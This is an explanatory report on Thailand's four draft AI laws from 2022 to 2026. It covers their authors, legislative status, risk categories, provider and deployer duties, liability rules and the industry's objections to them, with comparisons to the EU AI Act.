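# Thailand's draft laws on artificial intelligence, 2022 to 2026

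## The four drafts, their authors and their status

Thailand has no general statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022, two agencies of the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society (the digital ministry) have released four texts for public comment: a draft royal decree on AI businesses in 2022, a bill to promote AI innovation in 2023, a set of principles for a single law in 2025, and a complete draft Artificial Intelligence Act in July 2026. None has become law. The 2026 draft Act is the current text and, if parliament passes it, would be Thailand's first comprehensive AI regulation, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

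For now, Thai organisations rely on voluntary guidelines and whatever their industry's regulator has issued. The Securities and Exchange Commission has had a framework for AI in the capital market since 2023, and the central bank and the insurance regulator held a hearing on AI guidelines in 2025, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Any general AI act would have to fit around these sectoral rules.

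### The institutions and the two kinds of law

The digital ministry both promotes AI and oversees the agencies that draft rules for it. In August 2026 it launched TH-AI Passport, a scheme meant to give up to 5 million people access to commercial AI tools. The minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, described preparing the population for AI as part of a national action plan for 2022 to 2027, according to Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026).

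The Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE) wrote the 2022 draft decree. English-language reports now call it the National Board of Digital Economy and Society Office (BDE). Its forecasts give some idea of what a Thai AI law would regulate. According to Xinhua's *Thailand expects AI industry to reach 12.2 bln USD by 2030* (2026), the office valued the country's AI industry at 187 billion baht (about 5.5 billion US dollars) in 2026. Hardware and infrastructure, including electronic components and data centres, account for about 72 percent. Models, software and data services, the main concern of the four drafts, are the smallest but fastest-growing segment. The office also cited figures showing that 53.7 percent of Thai organisations use AI, up from 17.8 percent in 2024. More than half are therefore potential "deployers", the usual term for those who use an AI system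 in their own operations, rather than "providers", who supply one to others.

The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) wrote the other three texts. According to the Thai news site Spring News (2026), ETDA works on digital identity, oversees online platforms and helps small businesses adopt digital tools, and it describes itself as both regulator and facilitator. Besides proposing binding rules on AI, the agency already offers voluntary help through its AI governance centre, which writes guidelines, trains staff in public and private bodies and advises organisations that want to set up controls on their own use of AI.

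The four texts differ in legal form as well as authorship. An act needs the approval of both houses of parliament, the House of Representatives and the Senate. The executive makes a royal decree under powers granted by an existing act, which avoids the wait for a vote in parliament but limits the decree to what that act allows. *Thailand*, an overview of the first two drafts by the Baker McKenzie lawyers Buranatrevedhya and Saekow, explains that the 2022 draft decree was to rest on the Electronic Transactions Act of 2001, while ETDA intended its 2023 bill to stand as a separate act. The decree's criminal penalty for running a regulated AI business without registration, for instance, would have come from the 2001 act.

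In 2026 ETDA again drafted the law as an act, but the draft still leaves much of the content to royal decrees, which the executive would issue after Parliament had voted on the framework. These decrees would name the high-risk systems and could require registration or a licence for others.

### The EU AI Act

Lawyers most often compare the Thai drafts to the EU AI Act, a regulation that the European Union adopted in 2024. Its rules become stricter as the potential harm rises. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, for example in hiring or critical infrastructure, remain legal but carry extra duties. Chatbots and deepfakes carry disclosure duties, and most other uses carry few or no obligations. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and show that the system meets the requirements before it goes on the market.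 The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its separate rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but that date is no longer reliable because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, to as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026), a survey of AI governance abroad and in Thailand, reports that the Act was still taking effect in stages a year after that proposal.

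### From the 2022 decree to the 2026 draft Act

| Text | Author | Form | Open for comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 draft decree | ONDE | Royal decree under the Electronic Transactions Act of 2001 | Late 2022 |
| 2023 bill | ETDA | Separate act | 30 March to 13 April 2023, and again in mid-2023 |
| 2025 principles | ETDA | Statement of approach, without statutory text | May to June 2025 (sources differ on the closing date) |
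| 2026 draft Act | ETDA | Separate act | 9 July to 14 August 2026 |

Thai government bodies began to study other countries' approaches to AI regulation in 2022, and within months two of them had produced competing drafts. The first was ONDE's Draft Royal Decree on Business Operations that Use Artificial Intelligence Systems, on which ONDE held hearings in late 2022. The decree was meant to make commercial uses of AI transparent, safe and fair, and it followed the EU's approach of matching obligations to risk.

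ETDA's Draft Act on the Promotion and Support of AI Innovations in Thailand was instead meant to speed up the growth of a domestic AI industry through testing centres, data sharing and standard contract terms. The agency published it on 30 March 2023 and gave the public two weeks to respond, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft Artificial Intelligence Promotion and Support Act*. It held another hearing on an updated version in mid-2023.

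ONDE's decree could have made registration a condition of offering a high-risk system, while ETDA's bill would have given businesses that registered access to benefits such as an advisory "AI Clinic". The bill would also have let regulators list certain systems for close supervision, including some offered from abroad. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow still judged the decree stricter and thought the prospects of both uncertain.

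Neither draft advanced. After what the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins calls a two-year lull, ETDA held a session on 2 May 2025 to explain a new set of principles. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025) reports ETDA's view that the earlier drafts had followed the EU's legal framework and needed revisiting because of changes in Thai law and technology. The description of the drafts as following the EU fits ONDE's decree much better than ETDA's own bill, which was mostly about promoting AI. Critics had also complained that the earlier drafts were too broad and their rules too burdensome, according to the legal directory Global Law Experts.

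The resulting Draft Principles of the AI Law set out an approach and left the statutory wording for later. They were meant to combine ONDE's safeguards and ETDA's support for innovation in a single law, starting from the position that AI is a tool under human control and has no legal personality. The ministry's most senior civil servant, permanent secretary Wisit Wisitsora-at, backed them in June 2025. He stressed that all developers and service providers should operate under the same rules and that the aim was not to hamper investment (Leesa-nguansuk and Tortermvasana, 2025, *New AI law wins government support*, Bangkok Post).

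Sources disagree about when the 2025 consultation closed. AustCham Thailand's *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025), a notice from the Australian-Thai chamber of commerce, gives a deadline of 9 June, and Global Law Experts gives the full period as 10 May to 9 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency closed consultation on Principles of Artificial Intelligence Act* gives 23 June. The first two sources describe an upcoming deadline, while the third records a past closure, so the consultation was most likely extended by two weeks. This is an inference, so this report keeps both dates for now.

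At the end of June 2025, *An intelligent approach to AI governance* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025) reported that ETDA planned to submit the draft for cabinet consideration by the end of July. ETDA missed that date. Norton Rose Fulbright expected revisions, and possibly another hearing, to run to late 2025, but the work took longer. *Reading Thailand's Draft AI Law* (Kosada Law, 2026) reports that ETDA was still turning the principles into statutory language in March 2026.

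The full draft appeared in July 2026, and the sources again give two dates. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), dated 2 July, reports that ETDA released the text that day for a hearing of about 30 days. Baker McKenzie puts the release on 9 July, when the formal consultation opened according to Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The text must have been public before then, because Tun-atiruj (2026) analysed it on 7 July in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*. ETDA most likely released the draft on 2 July, during the AI Governance Week it had scheduled for 29 June to 3 July (Thailand4, *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026*), and opened the formal comment period a week later. The comment period ran to 14 August,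 just over five weeks, compared with two weeks for the first version of the 2023 bill.

The 2026 draft Act is intended to control AI according to its risk while encouraging its use. It would apply to AI activity that affects people in Thailand, even if that activity takes place abroad. It combines obligations for companies with measures to promote AI, such as supervised testing. The draft is the first complete bill to attempt general regulation of AI, and only in that sense are Tun-atiruj and Post Today correct to call it Thailand's first draft AI law, since there were earlier texts in 2022 and 2023.

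### The route to enactment and the present position

Most of the legislative process still lies ahead. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026), a note from a regional network of law firms, sets out the next steps. ETDA reviews the comments, consults the government agencies concerned and revises the draft where it sees fit. Once the agencies agree, the responsible ministry submits the bill to the cabinet for approval in principle, and the ordinary legislative process follows. Agreement could take time, because the draft leaves much of the detailed rule-making to regulators in other parts of government.

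Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) illustrates that ordinary process. It reports that on 20 October 2026 the cabinet took note of the status of 39 bills it had already approved. Five were with the Council of State, which advises the government on law and checks the drafting of bills. Two were with a committee that coordinates business with the House, 21 were before the House, and 11 had reached the Senate.

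The newspaper names all seven bills that had yet to reach parliament, and the AI bill is not among them. It names only some of the 32 bills in parliament, so the AI bill could be among those it leaves out. But the consultation had closed only two months earlier, and the bill would have had to clear agency review, the cabinet and the Council of State extraordinarily quickly. A bill for a new Electronic Transactions Act is before the House. If it passes, it may replace the 2001 act on which ONDE wanted to base its decree, which makes a simple return to the 2022 route less likely.

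The latest confirmed status dates from 18 November 2026, when Post Today reported that ETDA was still pushing the draft law forward. By early December there was no public sign of a revised text, a summary of the hearing or a cabinet decision. In September, Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had urged the country not to rush into strict EU-style legislation, according to Post Today's report of 25 September 2026 on his four proposals for regulating AI.

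Rajah & Tann Asia estimate that the law will take between six and 24 months to pass and take effect. Counted from July 2026, that means between January 2027 and July 2028. The early date now looks out of reach, with no cabinet approval in sight by December. Tilleke & Gibbins explain that the measures on launching AI products would take effect on publication, but the provisions on risk control, supervision and serious incidents would take effect only 180 days later. That delay alone would take up nearly all of the six-month minimum. The high-risk duties would also need a royal decree naming the systems they cover, which may not be ready within the 180 days.

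## Which AI systems would be banned or treated as high-risk, and who decides

The drafts' risk categories apply only to systems that count as AI. The 2022 draft decree defined AI using a list of techniques. The 2026 draft Act has no such list, so it is harder to tell which systems it covers.

### What counts as an AI system

The 2022 draft decree defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, to meet objectives that people set. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand’s Draft AI Regulation* (2023), the definition covered machine learning, logic-based and knowledge-based methods, statistical methods, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation. The same techniques appear in an annex to the European Commission's 2021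 proposal for the EU AI Act.

A company can check its product against a list like this, but the list is broad. It covers logic-based methods, which include programs that apply hand-written rules, as well as search and optimisation, which an ordinary route planner uses. The EU dropped the annex before it adopted its own law.

Section 5 of the 2026 draft Act covers any computer system developed "using artificial intelligence techniques" that can generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions with a possible effect on the physical or virtual world. Most of this follows the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly high-income countries, but the Thai test depends on how a system was built, and the draft does not define which techniques count. The OECD's test is whether the system "infers, from the input it receives, how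 to generate outputs", and the EU adopted nearly the same words in its final text.

In comments filed on the last day of the hearing, the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) asks ETDA to replace the phrase with the OECD's wording, which it argues would separate AI from conventional rule-based software. For example, a bank's program that rejects every loan applicant who earns less than 15,000 baht a month would probably fall outside the OECD definition, because a programmer wrote the rule and the program infers nothing. Under Section 5, whether the program counts as AI depends on whether a hand-written rule is an "artificial intelligence technique", and ONDE's 2022 list suggests that it might be.

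BSA represents makers of business software, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Workday and Palo Alto Networks. It also commented on the 2023 bill and the 2025 principles. BSA has an interest in the outcome because its members would have to comply with the law, but its point about the definition is hard to dispute. The fix would also take little redrafting, since Section 5 already follows the OECD in most other respects.

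The 2026 draft Act would exempt some activities that involve AI. Tilleke & Gibbins list personal and household use, educational research at universities with an ethics committee's approval, and research and development before a product reaches users. A royal decree could add exemptions. The EU has comparable exclusions for private use and research, but also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Thai draft instead includes national security among the fields in which the government may label a system high-risk.

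### The categories from draft to draft

All four texts sort AI by risk, but they differ in how much the law itself would settle.

| Text | Banned | High-risk | Other categories | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 draft decree | Four practices, close to the EU's 2021 proposal | Systems that need a conformity assessment | Limited-risk systems with transparency duties | The decree, with detailed criteria in later rules |
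| 2023 bill | A prohibited category | Systems that regulators list | General use | Mainly regulators |
| 2025 principles | Systems whose harm nobody can mitigate | Systems that may affect fundamental rights or public safety | Possible marking of AI-generated content | Sector regulators, with a central agency for the gaps |
| 2026 draft Act | Two named practices, plus any that a committee adds | Systems that affect one of seven fields | Systems that need notification, registration or a licence; transparency duties for AI-generated content | The committee for new bans; royal decrees for high-risk and licensed systems |
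| EU AI Act (as adopted in 2024) | Eight practices | Listed uses in eight areas, plus safety parts of regulated products | Disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes | Legislators, though the Commission can adjust the list of high-risk uses |

ONDE's decree stayed closest to the European model. It would have banned subliminal techniques (influencing people without their awareness), social scoring, and real-time remote biometric identification in public, such as matching faces on live camera footage against a database. The fourth ban is less clear. Tilleke & Gibbins describe it as covering systems that access sensitive information such as age or disability, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Thailand's draft AI law* refers to processing "sensitive attributes". Read literally, the ban would cover a hospital program that uses a patient's age. ONDE probably meant the same thing as the corresponding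 EU ban, which covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability.

High-risk systems, the tier below banned ones, would have needed a conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the legal requirements). Limited-risk systems would have been subject to transparency duties. The decree would not have applied to AI regulated by bodies such as the Bank of Thailand or the Securities and Exchange Commission if those bodies' own rules on transparency and fairness were at least as strict.

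The 2023 bill also had risk categories. According to a Bangkok Post article carried by the digital newsstand Magzter, both early drafts divided AI into prohibited, high-risk and general use. This simplifies the decree, which also had a limited-risk tier.

In 2025 ETDA removed the lists from the draft law. Its principles defined the two main categories only in general terms. "Prohibited-risk" AI meant systems whose harm nobody could mitigate, and using one might become a crime. "High-risk" AI could affect fundamental rights or public safety but would remain legal under strict conditions, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. Regulators would later decide which systems belonged in each category.

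The 2026 draft Act restores some of the removed content. Section 33 bans using subliminal techniques to manipulate people's thinking and behaviour, and processing irrelevant data in a way that causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale. It also lists "other risks as announced by the Committee", meaning the committee in charge of national AI planning.

Section 35 covers high-risk systems. As BSA describes it, a system can be designated high-risk only if its use affects national security, health, the environment, energy, communications, transport and logistics, or public utilities. The agency that supervises the activity must also consider the designation necessary. A royal decree then names the systems, and the extra duties apply only after that.

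A further royal decree could require companies to notify a regulator, register or obtain a licence before they deploy certain systems. The Electronic Transactions Act of 2001 already contains these three steps, so this part of the draft follows Thai practice more than EU law. Systems that need a licence could become the most strictly regulated category short of a ban, because they may not operate until an authority agrees, whereas high-risk systems may operate as long as the company fulfils its duties.

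Law firms count the categories differently. Baker McKenzie treats deepfakes, chatbots and generative AI as a fourth category with transparency obligations. Rajah & Tann Asia refers to "medium-risk" systems whose operators would have to take preventive measures and give AI-generated content machine-readable labels. Both firms appear to be describing the same provisions.

### What Thailand copied, dropped and changed

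The ban on subliminal manipulation comes from the EU. It was in the 2022 decree and remains in the 2026 draft. The 2026 draft no longer names social scoring, but its new ban on discrimination prohibits some of the same practices. The EU prohibits social scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, which is similar to the Thai ban's idea of "irrelevant data". The Thai ban does not require a score, but it applies only to discrimination on a broad scale.

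The two named bans do not include the 2022 draft's ban on live biometric identification. They also omit several bans that the EU added after 2021, such as those on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet and inferring employees' emotions at work. The committee could add any of these later.

The high-risk lists differ more. The EU's eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In most of these areas, an institution makes a decision about a person. The Thai fields are mostly physical systems and public functions whose failure would affect many people at once. The two lists overlap on critical infrastructure and to some extent on health, since the EU also treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. The Thai list leaves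 out schools, employers, lenders, police, border authorities and courts.

Netipatalachoochote (2025), in *Developing Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, compared the EU AI Act with the earlier Thai drafts and concluded that Thailand gave more weight to business growth and had fewer safeguards for fundamental rights. The fields in Section 35 suggest that this is still true. The 2025 principles had at least treated an effect on fundamental rights as a reason to classify a system as high-risk. The 2026 draft does have separate safeguards for the public sector. Tanaset (2026), in *Governance Meets Reality*, reports that government AI systems would need ethical impact assessments and would be listed in a public registry. Those measures could cover some uses by police or welfare offices, but they would not help someone turned down by a private employer or lender.

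The Thai draft also differs from EU law in how the banned and high-risk categories can be expanded. In the EU, a new ban requires new legislation. The Commission can add high-risk uses by itself, but only within the eight areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Thai draft reverses this by letting the committee take a product off the market with just an announcement, while requiring a royal decree for a high-risk label, which leaves the product on the market.

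### Two test cases

Software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates is a standard example of high-risk AI in the EU, whose list expressly includes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It would most likely not be high-risk in Thailand, because employment is not among the fields reported for Section 35.

Two other provisions could still apply to hiring software. If the software marked down applicants because of their home province, and many employers used it, the ban on broad discrimination from irrelevant data might make it illegal. If the ban did not apply, the software would have no high-risk duties, including any requirement to test it for bias. Under the other provision, hiring software would need registration or a licence only if the government decided to require it.

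Thailand's data protection law would apply in any case. Thienchai Na Nakorn, who chairs the country's privacy regulator, told the regulatory news service MLex that the law already provides an enforceable framework for AI that processes personal data, and that organisations should not wait for an AI act. Under the law, an applicant could ask what data an employer holds about them. But unlike the EU's law, it includes no specific right to avoid a decision made by a machine alone, so it covers applicants' data better than how they are ranked.

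A power company might use AI to detect intruders on its computer network. The tool learns normal traffic patterns and raises an alarm when traffic deviates from them. Energy is one of the Section 35 fields, and the tool plausibly has an impact on it, since a missed attack could cut off electricity. A royal decree could classify the tool as high-risk if the energy regulator thought it necessary.

The EU would probably reach the opposite result here too. Its high-risk list covers AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, but the preamble to the EU AI Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Similarly, BSA asks Thailand to presume that tools for threat detection and incident response are low-risk, even inside critical information infrastructure (the banks, hospitals, utilities and other organisations that Thai cybersecurity law singles out for protection). BSA argues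 that without this presumption, purely protective software could become high-risk simply because of the sector it runs in.

That argument is convincing for a tool that only raises alarms, but weaker for one that can disconnect equipment by itself, because a false alarm could then cause the outage the tool is meant to prevent. A presumption would work for both, as long as the regulator could rebut it for the second kind.

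BSA, a trade association whose members include Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, says high-risk uses should include decisions to hire, promote or dismiss people, and decisions on credit, healthcare and housing. The government's draft apparently leaves hiring out of its high-risk category.

### The case for sector regulators, and the objections

Tilleke & Gibbins reported in 2025 that ETDA supports delegation on the grounds that an industry's regulator understands its risks best. A central bank knows how lenders use credit models, and a health regulator knows what happens when a diagnostic program misses a tumour. Delegation also makes the law easier to update, since a regulator can revise a list without returning to parliament.

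Experience in finance supports this. The Bank of Thailand was consulting on AI guidelines in June 2025, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Drafts AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers* (2025), more than a year before ETDA had a full statutory text. Pachara Naripthaphan, the Securities and Exchange Commission board member who warned against hasty EU-style legislation, wants Thailand to set risk-based standards and deal with immediate problems through existing laws, Post Today reports. But the commission already has an AI framework, and industries without such a regulator would have less to rely on.

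BSA accepts the risk-based approach but objects to both of the main lists. It points out that Section 33 contains no criteria for the committee to use when adding bans. An announcement could outlaw a product that was legal when a company built it. BSA would prefer to delete the category. Failing that, it wants a short, closed list of specific practices, with periodic review and public consultation.

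Closing the list would resolve the uncertainty. Deleting the category would go much further than that requires, because it would also remove the two bans already spelled out in the draft. As a middle course, ETDA could keep the committee's power but write criteria into the Act, as the EU has done for its high-risk list.

BSA expects regulators to apply Section 35 inconsistently. Without a common threshold or method, the same capability could be high-risk in one sector and unregulated in another. BSA proposes a single list of high-risk uses, which a central authority would maintain and update after consulting industry. In June 2025, BSA had urged ETDA to focus on high-risk uses.

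Some inconsistency is reasonable. A program that predicts equipment failure matters more in a hospital's intensive care unit than in a shopping centre, and BSA says that risk depends on the use. The royal decree also lets the cabinet compare the regulators' proposals before they take effect. But each regulator would have drawn up its list by its own method, and the cabinet could not easily notice a use that no regulator had proposed, such as the hiring software. BSA's single list would deal with that software better than the current text does.

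MLex's *Thailand's draft AI rules are 'too broad' and raise privacy concerns* reports that experts also criticised the 2025 principles for being too broad, raising privacy concerns and having no safeguards for medium-risk uses.

The 2026 draft partly addresses the last of these. Makers of systems that generate images, audio or video would have to assess risks and mark the output, even if their systems were not designated high-risk. But those safeguards cover only synthetic content, not medium-risk decisions such as ranking job applicants or setting insurance prices.

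ETDA has also narrowed the scope somewhat by naming two bans and seven fields, where the principles had named none. Much is still undecided, because the draft, as Tun-atiruj describes it, relies heavily on sector regulators and delegated legislation. On privacy, ETDA did not restore the 2022 ban on live biometric identification. The draft also does not follow BSA's 2025 advice to regulate particular uses, since Section 35 still starts from fields rather than uses.

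### Which body would coordinate

Under the 2025 principles, sector regulators would handle their own industries, and a central agency would coordinate them and cover any area without a regulator. ETDA's AI governance centre would oversee the law, so Thailand would not need a new authority.

Accounts of the 2026 draft differ on who would oversee AI. Tanaset, a policy specialist at a Thai government office for higher education and science, describes a framework built around a new National AI Committee with legal powers, and says ETDA would enforce the law. Rajah & Tann Asia says the draft does not clearly designate a single regulator, and expects sector regulators to write the requirements for their industries. Digital Policy Alert reports that the draft would give the role to an existing national committee.

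The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Tanaset also mentions that a National AI Committee has operated under the prime minister since 2025, without a statute of its own. The draft would most likely give that committee a legal basis and new powers. It is separate from the National Digital Economy and Society Committee, chaired by the digital minister, which reviewed the structure of the draft on 29 June 2026. There would then be three levels, with the National AI Committee setting national policy and adding bans, sector regulators initiating high-risk designations, and ETDA acting against companies that broke the rules.

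On this reading, Rajah & Tann Asia is right that there is no single regulator, though ETDA has a central role. ETDA could enforce a high-risk designation but could not make one. If the energy and health regulators treated the same software differently, nothing in the published descriptions of the draft would let ETDA overrule either. The larger loss since 2025 is that the central agency no longer has the task of covering areas without a regulator. Section 35 relies on a supervisory agency to ask for a designation, and it is unclear which agency would ask for a use such as hiring, which occurs in every industry.

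## Duties, liability and state powers over AI companies

Once a royal decree names a system as high-risk, the 2026 draft Act would impose duties on the company that supplies it and the organisation that uses it. The draft's duties for AI-generated content would apply without a decree. The draft would also give the state powers that the EU AI Act lacks, including the power to set contract terms for some AI suppliers.

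| Who | Main duties in the 2026 draft Act | Nearest rule in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk AI (Section 36) | Make systems fit for purpose, transparent, fair and subject to human control | Similar, plus a conformity assessment before sale |
| Deployers of high-risk AI (Section 37) | Manage risks, follow the provider's instructions, assign capable overseers, keep logs for at least six months, report unforeseen risks | Similar, with the same minimum for logs |
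| Foreign providers (Section 40) | Appoint a representative in Thailand | Appoint a representative in the EU |
| Makers of image, audio and video generators (Section 43) | Assess and reduce risks, embed machine-readable marks | Machine-readable marks, also for text |
| Publishers of AI-generated content (Section 45) | Disclose the use of AI on six listed subjects | Disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest |
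| Platforms (Section 46) | Assess risks, take reports from users, verify and label AI content, prepare a yearly summary | None (a separate EU law covers platforms) |

### High-risk systems

Section 36 sets broad goals for providers. The regulator could add guidelines in 13 areas, including bias prevention, cybersecurity and complaint handling, but Tilleke & Gibbins describe this as optional. Rajah & Tann Asia object that the draft gives little guidance on which preventive measures are adequate or how to assess compliance.

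One argument for general wording is that acceptable error rates differ between uses such as cancer screening and forecasting electricity demand. But companies that fail these duties could face fines and claims for damages, so they need to know what the duties require. ETDA could make the guidelines compulsory and publish them before the duties apply.

Deployers would have more concrete tasks and would also have to limit the damage from any incident. The 2025 principles would have required them to notify people whose rights or interests their AI systems might affect, but Tilleke & Gibbins do not list that duty among those in the 2026 draft.

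### Foreign providers

Accounts of Section 40 differ. BSA says it applies to foreign providers of high-risk AI, as the 2025 principles did. Tilleke & Gibbins describe a wider duty on foreign providers that serve Thai deployers or users, and say the representative's powers depend on the type of system.

For some systems, the representative would need authority to act for the provider "without any limitation of liability". BSA wants ETDA to delete that phrase. Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act of 2019 uses the same wording for the representatives of foreign companies, and ETDA probably took it from there. It is unclear whether the representative would personally owe the provider's debts or only have the power to bind the provider. If representatives did owe those debts, small foreign providers might struggle to find anyone willing to represent them.

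BSA would prefer a contact person who could live anywhere. Such a person could answer questions, but a regulator or an injured person may also need someone in Thailand who can be served with court papers.

### AI-generated content

The six subjects that require disclosure are national security, elections, the credibility of investments, the properties of food or drugs, impersonation and illegal acts. An AI-generated doctor praising a food supplement would need a label, while an AI-generated cartoon usually would not.

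Post Today reports that Pachara Naripthaphan of the Securities and Exchange Commission favours using existing law first, and cites scams that use cloned voices as a problem existing law can handle. He is right that a disclosure rule adds little there, because scammers already break the law and will not label their calls. The rule would matter more for misleading content that is not clearly illegal, such as the supplement advertisement.

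Under Section 43, the machine-readable marks must follow international standards or standards that the committee announces. BSA asks ETDA to accept C2PA, an open standard for attaching a record of a file's origin and edits, rather than develop a Thai one. This would spare companies from marking the same video twice. But a screenshot does not keep the record, so platforms would still need other ways to verify content.

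BSA also wants the law to exclude visible marks and to exempt security alerts and log summaries. Excluding visible marks is reasonable only if platforms still have to display labels, because viewers cannot see machine-readable marks. The exemption for alerts and summaries may be unnecessary, because Tilleke & Gibbins describe Section 43 as covering only images, audio and video.

The draft imposes duties on developers and platform providers but defines neither term. BSA suggests defining a developer as an entity that "designs, codes, or produces" an AI system. This would help, but if a Bangkok studio retrained a foreign company's image model and sold it as an app, both companies might qualify as developers.

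Platforms may also face two sets of labelling rules from the same agency. ETDA is separately studying measures under a 2022 royal decree on digital platforms, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. The measures would require visible labels as well as machine-readable data, with exceptions for creative works that disclose their use of AI. BSA proposes taking the definition of "platform provider" from existing platform law, which would at least make both sets of rules apply to the same companies.

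### Suppliers to government and critical infrastructure

Sections 48 and 49 would let the committee designate some suppliers to government agencies and critical information infrastructure as "contract-controlled" AI businesses. The power covers companies that develop AI, supply AI systems or process data for AI systems. The committee could prescribe contract terms in seven categories, including data transfers abroad, security and what happens after a contract ends. Those terms would legally be part of the contract even if the parties left them out.

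The Consumer Protection Act of 1979 already gives another Thai committee a similar power over consumer contracts. The argument for extending it is that some public bodies also have little bargaining power. A provincial hospital, for example, is unlikely to persuade a global cloud company to change its standard terms on returning patient data.

BSA wants ETDA to delete both sections or replace them with non-binding guidelines. It argues that companies might not know the required terms when they negotiate, and that Thai privacy and cybersecurity laws already cover many of the same issues. It also notes that the EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI are voluntary. This comparison omits the EU's binding rules for financial firms, whose contracts with technology suppliers have had to cover data location, security and termination since January 2025.

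BSA's concern about timing is harder to answer, because a supplier that has agreed a price for five years cannot easily absorb the cost of a new security requirement in the second year. ETDA could address this by applying new terms only to contracts signed or renewed after publication. BSA also asks for published criteria, reasons for each designation and a way to have designations reviewed, which would limit the power to designate without removing it.

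Section 50 would let the committee require government agencies and critical infrastructure operators to use AI whose processing takes place in Thailand. The stated purpose is to protect "data of national importance", a term the draft does not define. The EU AI Act has no such requirement.

BSA argues that the rule would weaken security because processing data only in Thailand would cut tools off from threat information first observed elsewhere. Modern security tools compare activity across customers in many countries, so data from an attack on a bank in Singapore can help protect one in Bangkok. BSA probably overstates the effect, since a tool running in Bangkok could still download foreign threat data. But the tool might not be able to send Thai logs abroad for analysis, which would make it harder to detect attacks that span several countries.

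The government has reason to want some processing done in Thailand, because Thai courts can more easily reach equipment there and essential services would depend less on foreign data centres. Thailand has the fourth-largest data centre market in Southeast Asia, according to Rajah & Tann Asia, so many suppliers could probably comply at extra cost. But local processing gives only partial protection, because a foreign company that runs a Thai data centre may still have to obey its own government.

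As a fallback, BSA proposes a published list of government uses directly linked to national security, with a risk assessment for each. This would suit military or intelligence data but leave out hospitals and power companies, whose data the government may also have good reason to protect.

### Liability for damage

Section 62 would impose strict liability, so an injured person would not have to prove intent or negligence. It would also make the parties jointly liable. Baker McKenzie and Tilleke & Gibbins describe the rule without saying whether a company must first have broken the law. BSA says the rule covers damage "arising from violations of the Act". BSA's account is probably correct because it is more specific, and BSA, which opposes the section, had no reason to make it sound narrower.

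The Personal Data Protection Act supports this reading. An organisation that breaks that act must pay for the resulting damage, whether or not it acted intentionally or negligently. The act lists two numbered defences. One covers force majeure (an event beyond anyone's control) and the victim's own conduct, and the other covers compliance with an official order. Tilleke & Gibbins list the same three grounds as the defences under Section 62, while BSA counts two. If ETDA copied the older act's layout, both counts are right.

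A breach requirement would make Section 62 much narrower than the term "strict liability" suggests. BSA complains that the section exposes every AI system to the same unlimited liability, whatever its risk. But the maker of a program that sorts office files would have few duties to breach under the draft. Liability would apply mainly to high-risk systems and AI-generated content.

The 2025 principles were milder. A provider that failed to meet a prescribed standard would not automatically have committed a violation, but it could have been liable if the failure caused harm, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. Deployers could have been liable if they used AI with less care than a professional should. Neither could have escaped liability merely by arguing that the AI was unpredictable. Under the 2026 draft, a company that broke a duty would have to pay for the damage even if it had been careful.

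The EU AI Act has no rules on compensation. The EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, as The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who’s Actually Liable?* (2026) notes. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. Thailand would therefore go beyond the EU AI Act, but not so far beyond EU law as a whole.

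*Draft Product Defect Liability Act* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Siam Premier, describes another Thai bill that would impose strict liability, in this case on sellers of certain defective goods. The bill's remedies, such as repair and replacement, are for buyers and would rarely help someone harmed by another organisation's AI.

BSA asks ETDA to remove Section 62 and leave private claims to Thailand's existing fault-based law. It argues that regulators can already order corrections and impose fines, so private claims would punish companies twice for the same conduct. This is one of its weaker arguments, because a fine goes to the state and does not compensate the person harmed.

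BSA's argument about control is stronger. A cloud company cannot see how each customer uses its software, and a customer cannot inspect how the company trained it. If Section 62 retains joint liability, either could have to pay for the other's violation. BSA wants to limit each party's liability to its own acts and omissions and keep contracts that divide the risk enforceable.

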